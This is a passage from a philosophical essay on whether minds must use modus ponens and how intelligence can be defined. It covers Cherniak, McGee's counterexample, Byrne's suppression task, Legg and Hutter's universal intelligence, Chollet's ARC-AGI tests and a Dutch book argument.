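- **Perfect logic.** On this view a believer draws every conclusion that seems useful. No human being could meet this standard, since anyone who did would find most of mathematics trivial.
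- **Minimal logic.** On this view a believer draws some of the sound conclusions that seem useful by its own lights, but need not draw them all.

People do predict one another's behavior from their beliefs, and no finite creature is perfectly logical, so Cherniak concluded that we could only be using the minimal standard.

In Cherniak's main example, which happens to involve modus ponens, a person supposedly believes that if it rains the dam will break, and that it is raining. The person also believes that the dam is upstream and that the flood would be fatal, and doesn't want to die, yet never concludes that the dam will break and never runs. If the person were like this about everything, none of their actions would depend on their beliefs, and it would be pointless to say they had any. The same would be true of someone who drew only useless conclusions, such as inferring "p and p" from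 "p", then "p and p and p", and so on. Cherniak also required that a believer not do too many things that are inappropriate given its beliefs, because a creature that behaved at random would sometimes act sensibly by luck.

Perfect consistency is just as unattainable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from Cherniak's later book, in which a very fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check 140 independent beliefs for consistency. The encyclopedia describes this as checking 1.4 tredecillion pairs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger number, about 1.4 × 10⁴², counts the possible combinations of true and false across all 140 beliefs.

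Cherniak's condition requires a believer to make some inferences but doesn't specify which. He compared it to a cluster of properties, any of which may be missing as long as some are present. He allowed that there might be a "core" of obvious inferences that every believer must make, but explicitly left open whether modus ponens belongs to it. He came closer to requiring specific inferences of human beings. Suppose a man has in mind both that his landlord will be angry if he practises the trumpet and that he is practising it now. Cherniak thought that if the man didn't conclude that the landlord will be angry, this would be, at best, a special aberrant case. But he based this on facts about human memory and which inferences humans find easy, and he thought it easy to imagine believers whose memories work differently.

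This means that something could be a mind without accepting modus ponens. A villager below the dam might believe that either the rain will hold off or the dam will break, see the rain start, and run. The villager has ruled out one of two possibilities without using any "if". If we counted this as modus ponens because it serves the same function, "every mind uses modus ponens" would mean little more than that every mind draws conclusions. We could no longer use it to predict that a mind will be persuaded by an argument presented to it in the form "if A then B".

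The encyclopedia reports two objections to Cherniak. Dennett and Davidson doubted that inconsistent people have definite beliefs at all. If Albert believes p, which entails q, but also believes that q is false, it is hard to describe how he takes the world to be. Cherniak answered that people with finite minds will miss some consequences, and that we understand them perfectly well anyway. Anthony Appiah worried instead that the condition demands too little. An agent that removed a few of its inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays, would satisfy Cherniak's condition on consistency. Cherniak could answer by using psychology to determine which inferences a given kind of creature finds easy, and hence which failures should count against it. This helps with human beings, but with an unfamiliar mind we would first have to learn which inferences it finds easy.

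### Whether understanding "if" requires modus ponens

In *Knowledge of Logic* (2000) and *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Paul Boghossian tried to connect minds with modus ponens through the meaning of "if". On his account, a thought is about "if", rather than "and" or "or", because of the part it plays in reasoning, and a disposition to infer by modus ponens is central to that part. Somebody without the disposition therefore has no thoughts of the form "if A then B", and can't even wonder whether modus ponens is a good rule. Boghossian used this to explain how people may be entitled to reason by the rule before they have any argument for it. The view has some intuitive support, because someone who asserted both premises and denied the conclusion would seem not to understand "if", as Fabrizio Cariani and Lance Rips remark in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* (2015).

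However, a rule isn't good just because it is part of a word's meaning. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", with two rules: from any statement A, infer "A tonk B" for any statement B, and from "A tonk B", infer B. These rules let us go from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk pigs fly", and from that to "pigs fly". Anyone who uses "tonk" as Prior defined it must accept these steps, but nobody should use it. Boghossian therefore limited his claim to concepts that are not defective. He then had to explain what makes a concept defective in a way that doesn't depend on already knowing which rules are good.

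Timothy Williamson attacked the link between understanding and inference in *Understanding and Inference* (2003) and *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He argued that an expert may reject a rule on theoretical grounds, perhaps mistakenly, and still understand the words in it. Such experts talk with colleagues, follow the objections to their theories and use the words in ordinary conversation as everyone else does. Their opponents say they are wrong about a word such as "if", but would find it odd to say they don't know the word. Williamson cited a real example, the logician Vann McGee.

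McGee's *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985) uses the United States presidential election of 1980. Shortly before the vote, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. Someone who had read the polls had good reason to believe two things:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
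2. A Republican will win.

Modus ponens gives the conclusion that if Reagan does not win, Anderson will. But readers of the polls had no reason to believe this, because Carter would almost certainly win if Reagan lost.

Suppose Reagan has a 70 per cent chance of winning, Carter 29 and Anderson 1. The first premise is certain, because Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans running. The second has a probability of 71 per cent. Anderson wins in only one in thirty of the cases where Reagan loses, so we should be only about 3 per cent confident in the conclusion. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. Here the doubts about the premises add up to 29 percentage points, while the doubt about the conclusion is about 97.

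One way to save modus ponens is to read "if A then B" as logic textbooks do, as meaning "either A is false or B is true". The conclusion then means that Reagan or Anderson will win, which has a probability of 71 per cent, so the argument no longer leads to an improbable conclusion. But on this reading "if Reagan does not win, a penguin will" is also at least 70 per cent probable. A more attractive reply is that "if" limits the possibilities under consideration. In the first premise, "if Reagan does not win" applies only to outcomes in which a Republican wins, which leaves Anderson. In the conclusion, it applies to every outcome, and Carter wins in nearly all of those where Reagan does not. The same words therefore mean different things in the two places, and the argument only looks like modus ponens. McGee thought that the rule fails in some cases where the second half of the conditional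 is itself a conditional, and that it is otherwise reliable.

Williamson's argument requires only that McGee understands "if", not that he is right, and his understanding seems beyond dispute. Boghossian's defenders can limit their claim to simple conditionals, for which McGee accepted modus ponens, but modus ponens fails even for simple textbook conditionals in Graham Priest's logic of paradox. The defenders can also say, probably correctly, that McGee and Priest still infer by modus ponens when they are told that if they miss the bus they will have to walk, and then miss it. Williamson thinks a person could lose even these habits and still understand "if", because competence with the word shows in many other ways.

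Williamson seems to be right about a single speaker. It is much harder to imagine a whole population who had a word that meant "if" but never made the inference from any conditional. Boghossian's argument still supports a claim, but only about how most speakers use the word most of the time. Because that claim allows exceptions, one dissenter can't refute it, and nobody can use it to show that a particular mind must accept the rule.

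### What people and language models do with conditionals

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne found a simple way to get ordinary people to withhold a conclusion that follows by modus ponens. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (Emmanuelle-Anna Dietz Saldanha and Antonis Kakas, 2020) describes the design. Byrne gave one group two premises, "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write". Participants had to choose what necessarily followed: she will study late in the library, she will not, or she may or may not. A second group read the same premises plus "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library". For a third group, the added premise was "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library".

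In the first two groups, 96 per cent concluded that she will study late. In the third, 38 per cent did. Byrne also replaced the second premise with other facts, to test three further inferences:

| Fact given, and conclusion drawn | Essay conditional alone | With the textbooks conditional | With the library-open conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay, so she will study late (modus ponens) | 96% | 96% | 38% |
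| She will not study late, so she has no essay (valid) | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| She will study late, so she has an essay (invalid) | 71% | 13% | 54% |
| She has no essay, so she will not study late (invalid) | 46% | 4% | 63% |

*Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) reports that Byrne argued people suppress valid inferences in the same way as fallacious ones. She took this as evidence against the theory that the mind has a built-in rule of modus ponens. Supporters of the theory answered that the rule applies only to premises people accept, and that the sentence about the library makes them doubt the first premise. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas offer a similar explanation. Once participants think of the library closing, they can build a respectable argument that the woman in the example will not study there, so the conclusion that she will study late becomes only plausible.

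Cariani and Rips report that the effect is robust. In earlier research, adults accepted plain modus ponens between 89 and 100 per cent of the time, but only about half accepted it across the studies that added a conditional like the one about the library. On their theory, a conditional is true if its second half holds in every situation under consideration where its first half holds. Mentioning the library's opening hours makes participants consider situations they had been ignoring, including some where she has an essay but the library is closed. The 62 per cent who did not draw the conclusion may have reasoned correctly but no longer believed one of the premises.

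Like Quine's linguist, this account explains away a breach of logic by reinterpreting the sentences, but here the reinterpretation has independent support. The sentence about textbooks has the same grammatical form as the one about the library and leaves acceptance at 96 per cent, so the difference must come from what participants know about libraries. A defender of modus ponens therefore has evidence that Byrne's participants doubted a premise and kept the rule. The experiment shows that refusing to draw the conclusion is weak evidence that someone lacks the rule, and even weaker evidence that the person lacks a mind.

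Researchers now put related questions to language models. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on linguists' work on "conditional perfection", the habit of hearing "if" as "if and only if". If a parent says "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten pounds", most children will infer that they'll get nothing if they don't mow it. Strictly, this is the fallacy in the last row of the table, but a child who didn't infer it would understand the parent less well. A language model might follow the textbook meaning of "if" and miss such hints, and a criterion that rewarded following the textbook would then rank it above most people.

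*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests 28 models on 20 problems about rules that allow exceptions. One problem is whether, given that adults have driving licences and Mary has none, we can tentatively infer that Mary is not an adult. GPT-4 answered yes and Mixtral 8x7B, also from 2023, answered no. Reasonable people might also disagree about this inference, and by Cherniak's standard neither answer would show whether a model has beliefs.

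### Standards for ascribing beliefs to language models

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein made the philosophers' question practical by asking when researchers may describe a pattern inside a language model as a belief. They proposed four standards. The pattern should be accurate on matters where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a model that treats "Paris is in France" as very likely treats "Paris is not in France" as very unlikely. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it, so that changing the pattern changes what the model does.

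Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), shows why coherence matters. Other researchers had trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes could do well on sentences like those in their training but fail on sentences with an added "not". Either the model had wildly incoherent beliefs, or the probes had picked up something other than belief. The second explanation is more plausible, and researchers who require beliefs to be coherent would prefer it.

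This is Davidson's assumption applied to experiments, and it has the same drawback. Researchers who discard every incoherent pattern can't then conclude that language models' beliefs are coherent, because they selected the patterns for coherence. They could still test for coherence by identifying patterns through accuracy and use alone, and then measuring how coherent those patterns are.

### Enoch's shmagents

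Someone might still insist on the strict definition, under which anything that fails to infer by modus ponens is not a mind. David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) replies to moves of this kind. Enoch was criticising philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who hope to derive standards of conduct from what it takes to be an agent. They argue that anyone who acts is already committed to certain aims. Enoch imagined a person who accepts this argument and is content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks those aims. Pointing out that shmagents are not agents gives this person no reason to become an agent.

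Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that nobody can stand outside agency in this way, since asking for a reason to be an agent is already something that agents do. Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to leave a game doesn't by itself give a player a reason to care about winning it. A version of Ferrero's reply has some force in logic, because a human sceptic who demands an argument for modus ponens and draws conclusions from the answer is already relying on inferences of the kind in question. But this works only against someone who argues, and the strange minds that prompted the dispute included creatures that never ask for reasons.

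We could call systems that don't make the required inferences "shminds". If a shmind controlled the sluices of Cherniak's dam, calling it that instead of a mind would not make it more likely to open them. People downstream would have to study how it works to learn whether it would respond to a warning. They also couldn't tell from the label whether its conclusions were mistaken.

The criterion can still produce findings if people identify minds by something other than modus ponens. Cherniak starts from one such test, in which a thing has beliefs if observers can predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Observation could then show whether everything that passes the test infers by modus ponens. Nearly all adult humans do so in simple cases. The criterion becomes a dodge when something passes the test but rejects modus ponens, and someone responds by no longer calling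 it a mind. One sign of a dodge is that the person still predicts the thing's behaviour from its beliefs while denying that it has any.

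## Defining intelligence by accuracy or success across many environments

Rationality can be defined by how often a mind is right, regardless of how it reasons. One commenter in the 2013 thread proposed that a mind is sufficiently sane or intelligent if it tends strongly enough to draw true conclusions from a wide enough range of evidence. This definition doesn't mention modus ponens. The commenter connected the two by adding the beliefs that modus ponens yields true conclusions and that a habit of inferring against it leads to false ones. Anyone who holds these beliefs will expect sane minds to use modus ponens, but that expectation doesn't follow from the meaning of "sane" alone. The commenter pointed out that if there could be a world where modus ponens failed, a sane mind living there would not use it.

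So the criterion is not circular in content, but anyone can reason the same way about anything they already believe. A young-earth creationist can say that sane minds tend towards the truth and will therefore agree that the earth is young. Agreement on a claim becomes evidence for it only if someone measures the minds' accuracy on other questions and then checks what the accurate ones think about the claim.

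Avoiding mistakes also doesn't quite require modus ponens. A mind that concludes "not B" from "A" and "if A then B" will often be wrong, but one that concludes nothing makes no mistakes. The definition therefore has to require many true conclusions as well as few false ones. Even then, a mind might reach the true conclusions by other rules, as the villager below Cherniak's dam did.

Anyone measuring accuracy has to choose which questions to ask. The choice hardly matters for modus ponens because its conclusion is true in every environment where its premises are, setting aside McGee's nested conditionals. But expecting the future to resemble the past, or preferring simple theories, works in some environments and not in others. Someone applying the criterion can't judge these habits without first deciding which environments count and how much weight to give each.

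### Why no predictor is best everywhere

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, shows the problem with giving every possible environment the same weight. As François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) summarises it, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem. A similar result holds for prediction, and a three-bit case is small enough to check by hand.

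Suppose an environment is a sequence of three bits, and a predictor sees the first two and guesses the third. One predictor, the repeater, guesses that the third bit will match the second, and another, the reverser, guesses that it will differ. The last three columns of the table give three ways of weighting the eight possible sequences.

| Sequence | Who is right | Equal weights | Runs favoured | Runs excluded |
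|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | repeater | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 001 | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 010 | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 011 | repeater | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 100 | repeater | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 101 | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 110 | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 111 | repeater | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Repeater's score** | | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/3** |
| **Reverser's score** | | **1/2** | **1/3** | **2/3** |

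If all sequences have equal weight, no predictor can have an average accuracy above one half. After any first two bits, one possible sequence continues with 0 and the other with 1, so any guess is right in exactly one of them. The same holds for longer sequences.

The weights in the "runs favoured" column are the probabilities that Laplace's rule gives to the eight sequences. Scoring predictors with these weights favours those that match the expectations of the ordinary learner at the urn, so it is no surprise that the repeater wins. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because using them means assuming that the past is no guide to the future. A reasoner who gave each sequence a probability of 1/8 would have the maximum-entropy prior and would never learn from experience.

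Chollet notes that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which the tasks that matter in our universe would not fit. The theorem therefore does not show that induction is useless in the actual world, but it does show that any argument for the accuracy of induction needs a premise about which environments are likely. Defenders of meta-induction, the practice of copying whichever methods have predicted best so far, look for guarantees that hold without such a premise.

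Human intelligence seems to depend on its environments too. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of points. Chollet cites research in which people solved small versions on a flat map quickly and almost perfectly. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. The two tasks look similar, but our ancestors had far more reason to look for short routes than long ones.

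One could count only the environments that a mind actually meets, as the better definition in the urn example did, but applying the result to the future again requires induction.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to cover all environments at once is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into a sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

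Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- **π** is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- **μ** is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the same history.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
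- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer called the *reference machine*.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
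- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their environments, the agent can choose "up" or "down" and receives a reward whenever its choice differs from the one before. The rewards halve each round, so the total stays within the limit. An agent that always alternates does as well as possible. A basic agent that only keeps statistics on which action paid off after which observation can't learn to alternate, because it doesn't remember its own last move. Even so, this basic agent scores higher overall than Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue excels in one environment, which has a fairly long description, and does very badly in nearly all the others.

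Legg and Hutter gave two justifications for the weights. The first is that nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally, which is true but doesn't rule out any unequal weighting. The second is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They noted that in intelligence tests, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but continues with 58. They wanted a measure under which agents are, on average, "rewarded for correctly applying Occam's razor".

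Legg and Hutter sometimes valued Occam's razor above success. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "yes". Unknown to the player, saying "yes" to the thirteenth note gets the player shot. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" at that point and survive. Legg and Hutter still thought "yes" was the more intelligent answer.

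The number series shows that people who write intelligence tests reward simple answers, but it justifies this only on their own tests, where 10 is a good guess because the test writer made up the series with a simple rule in mind. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar view of the whole measure. It supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

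An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can evaluate a plan by multiplying the reward the plan would earn in each environment by that environment's probability, then adding up the results. If the probabilities are 2^(−K(μ)), the sum is exactly Υ. The agent that plans with this Occamian prior therefore gets the highest score by construction. Hutter had already described this agent, which he called AIXI, and he and Legg derived their measure from its equations. So the claim that the most intelligent possible agent is Occamian restates the weights. In the terms used earlier, the measure is circular in content if the target argument is Occam's razor. It is also largely circular in motive, because the independent reason supports some unequal weighting but not this one in particular.

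The claim is only partly built in, because the measure scores an agent's behaviour and not how the agent produces it. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a table listing AIXI's moves for a long enough stretch would score almost as well as AIXI, even though such a table has no hypotheses, simple or otherwise. The definition also doesn't settle which of two buildable machines scores higher, and the better machine could turn out to give little weight to simplicity. The formula doesn't mention modus ponens either, so an argument about that rule could use the formula without this kind of circularity.

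### How the reference machine changes the scores

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, much as a recipe's length depends on its language. A lasagne recipe is shorter in a language with a single word for "make a white sauce". Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other given a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter found this limit somewhat reassuring. They conceded that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

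But a fixed number of bits can make a large difference, because every bit doubles or halves a weight. Leike and Hutter proved that the scores depend almost completely on the machine. Their simplest construction starts with AIXI as defined by some ordinary machine. It uses an environment where AIXI's first move leads to no reward ever again, while any other first move leads to full reward forever. A different reference machine can have such a short program for this environment that the environment gets a weight of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for all the others. On this machine's scale, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999.

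They also showed that the choice of reference machine can make almost any agent appear highly intelligent. For any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy but withholds all reward forever once the agent departs from it. An agent that plans with these weights will keep to the policy unless its prospects are already very poor. It never finds out whether the punishment is real, because while it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see without the punishment. With a suitable machine of this kind, even doing nothing comes as close to the top score as one likes. If the agent has a limited lifetime, some other machine gives every policy the top score.

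These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but excluding them requires saying what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from how easily machines can imitate one another, by looking for a stable distribution over all of them, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to pick a standard machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and that it can imitate, with a short translation program. But one still has to choose the standard machine. This test may not exclude much either, since one machine that makes agents obey an arbitrary policy, until their expected reward falls below about a thousandth, can run a standard machine's programs with about ten extra bits. Without an independent account of what makes a machine natural, "natural machine" has the same problem as "sensible prior" in the bad definition of urn rationality.

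The choice of machine affects pure prediction less. If the task is only to guess the next bit of a computable sequence, changing the machine adds no more than a fixed number of mistakes. This is because the predictor sees the right answer whatever it guesses, whereas an agent that avoids an action never learns what would have happened. But the guarantee is of little use if the fixed number is larger than the number of guesses the predictor will ever make.

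Leike and Hutter discuss a fix by Tor Lattimore, who in 2013 made an agent explore more than its own expectations justify. With any reference machine, this agent's average performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation. But an agent can also meet that condition by walking into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, because no agent could do better from there. Lattimore's agent also has to try actions that it expects to have extremely bad results. Guaranteed success in the very long run is therefore a poor account of good sense in a single lifetime.

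Another definition drops the weights and calls an agent rational if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Economists call this *Pareto optimality*. If all computable environments count, this definition avoids circularity by counting every agent as rational. For one agent to do better than another in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some other environment rewards the second agent's next move forever and gives nothing for the first's, so the first agent does not do at least as well everywhere.

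### The part of Occam's razor that comes free

One small part of Occam's razor follows from arithmetic. If a reasoner spreads probability over infinitely many hypotheses, at most 99 of them can each have a probability above 1 per cent, because a hundred would add up to more than 100 per cent. Similarly, at most 999 can each be above a tenth of a per cent, and only finitely many can be above any threshold greater than zero. Suppose the complexity of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program for it. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so infinitely many hypotheses must include ever longer programs. For each threshold, there is a length beyond which no hypothesis has a probability above it. Probability must therefore fall towards zero as complexity grows, even if the reasoner has no preference for simplicity.

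But this doesn't determine where the probabilities start to fall. A reasoner could give 99.9 per cent to one hypothesis whose shortest program is a billion bits long and share the rest among all the others. The weights in Leike and Hutter's constructions are similar. They give every environment some positive weight and total no more than one, which is all that the formal definition of a "universal" prior requires. The anti-inductive reasoner can also keep within the limit on total probability, because a mind will only ever compare finitely many hypotheses, and their probabilities can be in any order.

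By the substitution test, the argument does not defend simplicity in particular. Someone could sort the hypotheses by length and then reverse the first trillion, so that the most complex of these come first. Probability must eventually fall along that list too, for the same reason. The argument supports only the conclusion that nobody can assign equal probability to infinitely many hypotheses.

Some researchers think simplicity is the wrong thing to look for. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, builds on an earlier paper called "The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest". Roughly, a weak hypothesis rules out little while still fitting the data. "The café opens every day" is shorter than "the café opens every day, except perhaps on public holidays", but the second is weaker and would still be true if the café closed at Christmas. Preferring weak hypotheses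 doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, because it can beat preferring short ones only under some weightings of the tasks.

Chollet also doubts that the shortest rule that fits past data will handle new data. In his example, the point at −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and the point at 0.15 has the label "true". The very short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both. A longer program stores both points and gives any new point the label of its nearest neighbour. If the next point, at −0.1, is "true", the longer program labels it correctly and the short rule doesn't. The reverse would happen if that point were "false", so the example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not how often it does.

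### Chollet's declared assumptions

Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, takes the opposite view to Legg and Hutter on how to choose environments. He thinks universal intelligence is the wrong goal, because any measure of intelligence depends on some range of tasks, and that people should state that range openly. He chooses the tasks that matter to human beings. He compares intelligence with physical fitness, which lets a person do a wide range of things, such as run, swim and climb, but does not equip anyone for the surface of Venus.

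He also rejects skill as a measure of intelligence. A programmer can give a machine skill at a task by writing the solution into it, or by supplying so much practice data that it need only look up the closest case. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the company let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula is:

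intelligence = average over tasks of value × skill × [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

"Value" is how much the person measuring cares about the task, which Chollet calls subjective. "Skill" is the level that counts as solving it. He measures the other quantities against the length of the shortest program that reaches this level. "Priors" are the share of that program that the system in effect already has at the start, and "experience" is the relevant new information it receives in training. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the program that would still be missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that lead to success.

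Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with the equivalent of 200 bits of prior knowledge and needs 300 more from experience, while another starts with 600 and needs 400 more. As fractions of the solution's length, prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.5 for the first system and 1 for the second. If the difficulty is the same for both, the first is twice as intelligent on this task, even though both end up equally skilled.

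To compare machines fairly with people, Chollet proposed a test that states all the knowledge it takes for granted. He took his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what human beings know from birth:

- **Objects** hold together, persist, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents** have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Small numbers** can be compared, added and subtracted.
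- **Space** has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

Because the list is public, anyone can check it against any target argument. If A is "the world consists of lasting objects", the test is circular in content. It contains only tasks where that assumption helps, so high scorers' belief in lasting objects would be no evidence that such objects exist. If A is Occam's razor, the test avoids circularity much better than Legg and Hutter's, because its formula gives no extra weight to simple tasks and gives more credit for tasks where the shortest rule that fits the training cases fails. Like theirs, though, the formula measures program lengths on a fixed reference machine, so its exact values also depend on the choice of machine.

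### What the ARC-AGI results measure

Chollet turned these principles into a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. In the older versions, which Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes, each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to let shapes fall as if under gravity. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the newest version in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal as well as the rules.

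The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. The human is the second best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A machine that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 per cent for that level. A machine that takes fewer actions than the human gets no extra credit.

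AI systems' scores on this test rose from almost zero to the maximum within nine months. The figures for March and July come from The Decoder, those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for December from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | With an adapter for the provider's models |
|---|---|---|---|
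| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest of the grid versions, rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which it intends as a test of the ability to invent new ideas.

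The gap between the two setups also shows how much a score depends on test conditions. The adapter lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard setup lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. Both setups are reasonable, but the choice between them determines whether GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above or below a rival. An 80 per cent threshold for "sufficiently intelligent" would include this model under one setup and exclude it under the other.

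People can also tailor a system to a set of environments once it is published. Cognizant's researchers designed a small model around the structure of ARC grids and trained it only on ARC data. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a similar pattern on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

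*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than intelligence in general. The results from Cognizant and Witness give this objection some support, but it counts for less against the strongest models, which now also prove famous mathematical conjectures. Chollet's own formula raises a difficulty that seems harder to answer. The ARC-AGI scores record skill and, in the newest version, how few actions a system needs, but not the priors and experience that the formula divides by. Chollet wrote in 2019 that people shouldn't use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, and language models have read much of what humans have written. Their scores therefore show that they can solve these games, but not how intelligent they are by his definition.

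ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Players get credit for winning in few actions, whatever theories they hold, so a model could in principle have won with a long description of each game. This is better evidence that successful minds favour compact theories than anything Legg and Hutter's measure could provide, but it applies only to these games. Human designers made them for other people to work out, and a game that people can work out in one sitting probably has fairly short rules.

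## Defining rationality by guarantees against loss

Legg and Hutter had to choose weights because they averaged success over many environments. A guarantee that holds in every environment involves no averaging, so it needs no weights. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed two such guarantees as criteria for rationality. One is that nobody can sell the reasoner a set of bets that is certain to lose it money, and the other is that the reasoner never falls far behind the best of its rivals. Neither is stated in terms of modus ponens, induction or simplicity, and anyone who dislikes losing has a reason to want both.

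### A Dutch book for modus ponens

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent considers fair one at a time but that together lose it money whatever happens. The idea depends on treating an agent's *credence* in a statement, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, as its fair price for a bet on that statement. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in rain will buy or sell for 90p a bet that returns £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone whose credences break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book.

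Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in A, 0.9 in "if A then B" and only 0.5 in B, where "if A then B" has its textbook logical meaning, "not-A or B". A bookmaker sells the agent bets on the first two for 90p each and buys a bet on B from it for 50p, so the agent has paid a net £1.30 before any bet pays out.

| Case | Receives on A | Receives on "not-A or B" | Owes on B | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
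| A true, B true | £1 | £1 | £1 | −£0.30 |
| A true, B false | £1 | 0 | 0 | −£0.30 |
| A false, B true | 0 | £1 | £1 | −£1.30 |
| A false, B false | 0 | £1 | 0 | −£0.30 |

The agent never gets back more than £1, so it loses at least 30p. To avoid this book, it would need a credence of at least 0.8 in B, so that its doubt about the conclusion did not exceed its total doubt about the premises. McGee's election example seemed to break this limit. Here the doubts about the premises add up to 0.2 and the doubt about the conclusion is 0.5, and the excess of 0.3 corresponds to the 30p the agent is sure to lose.

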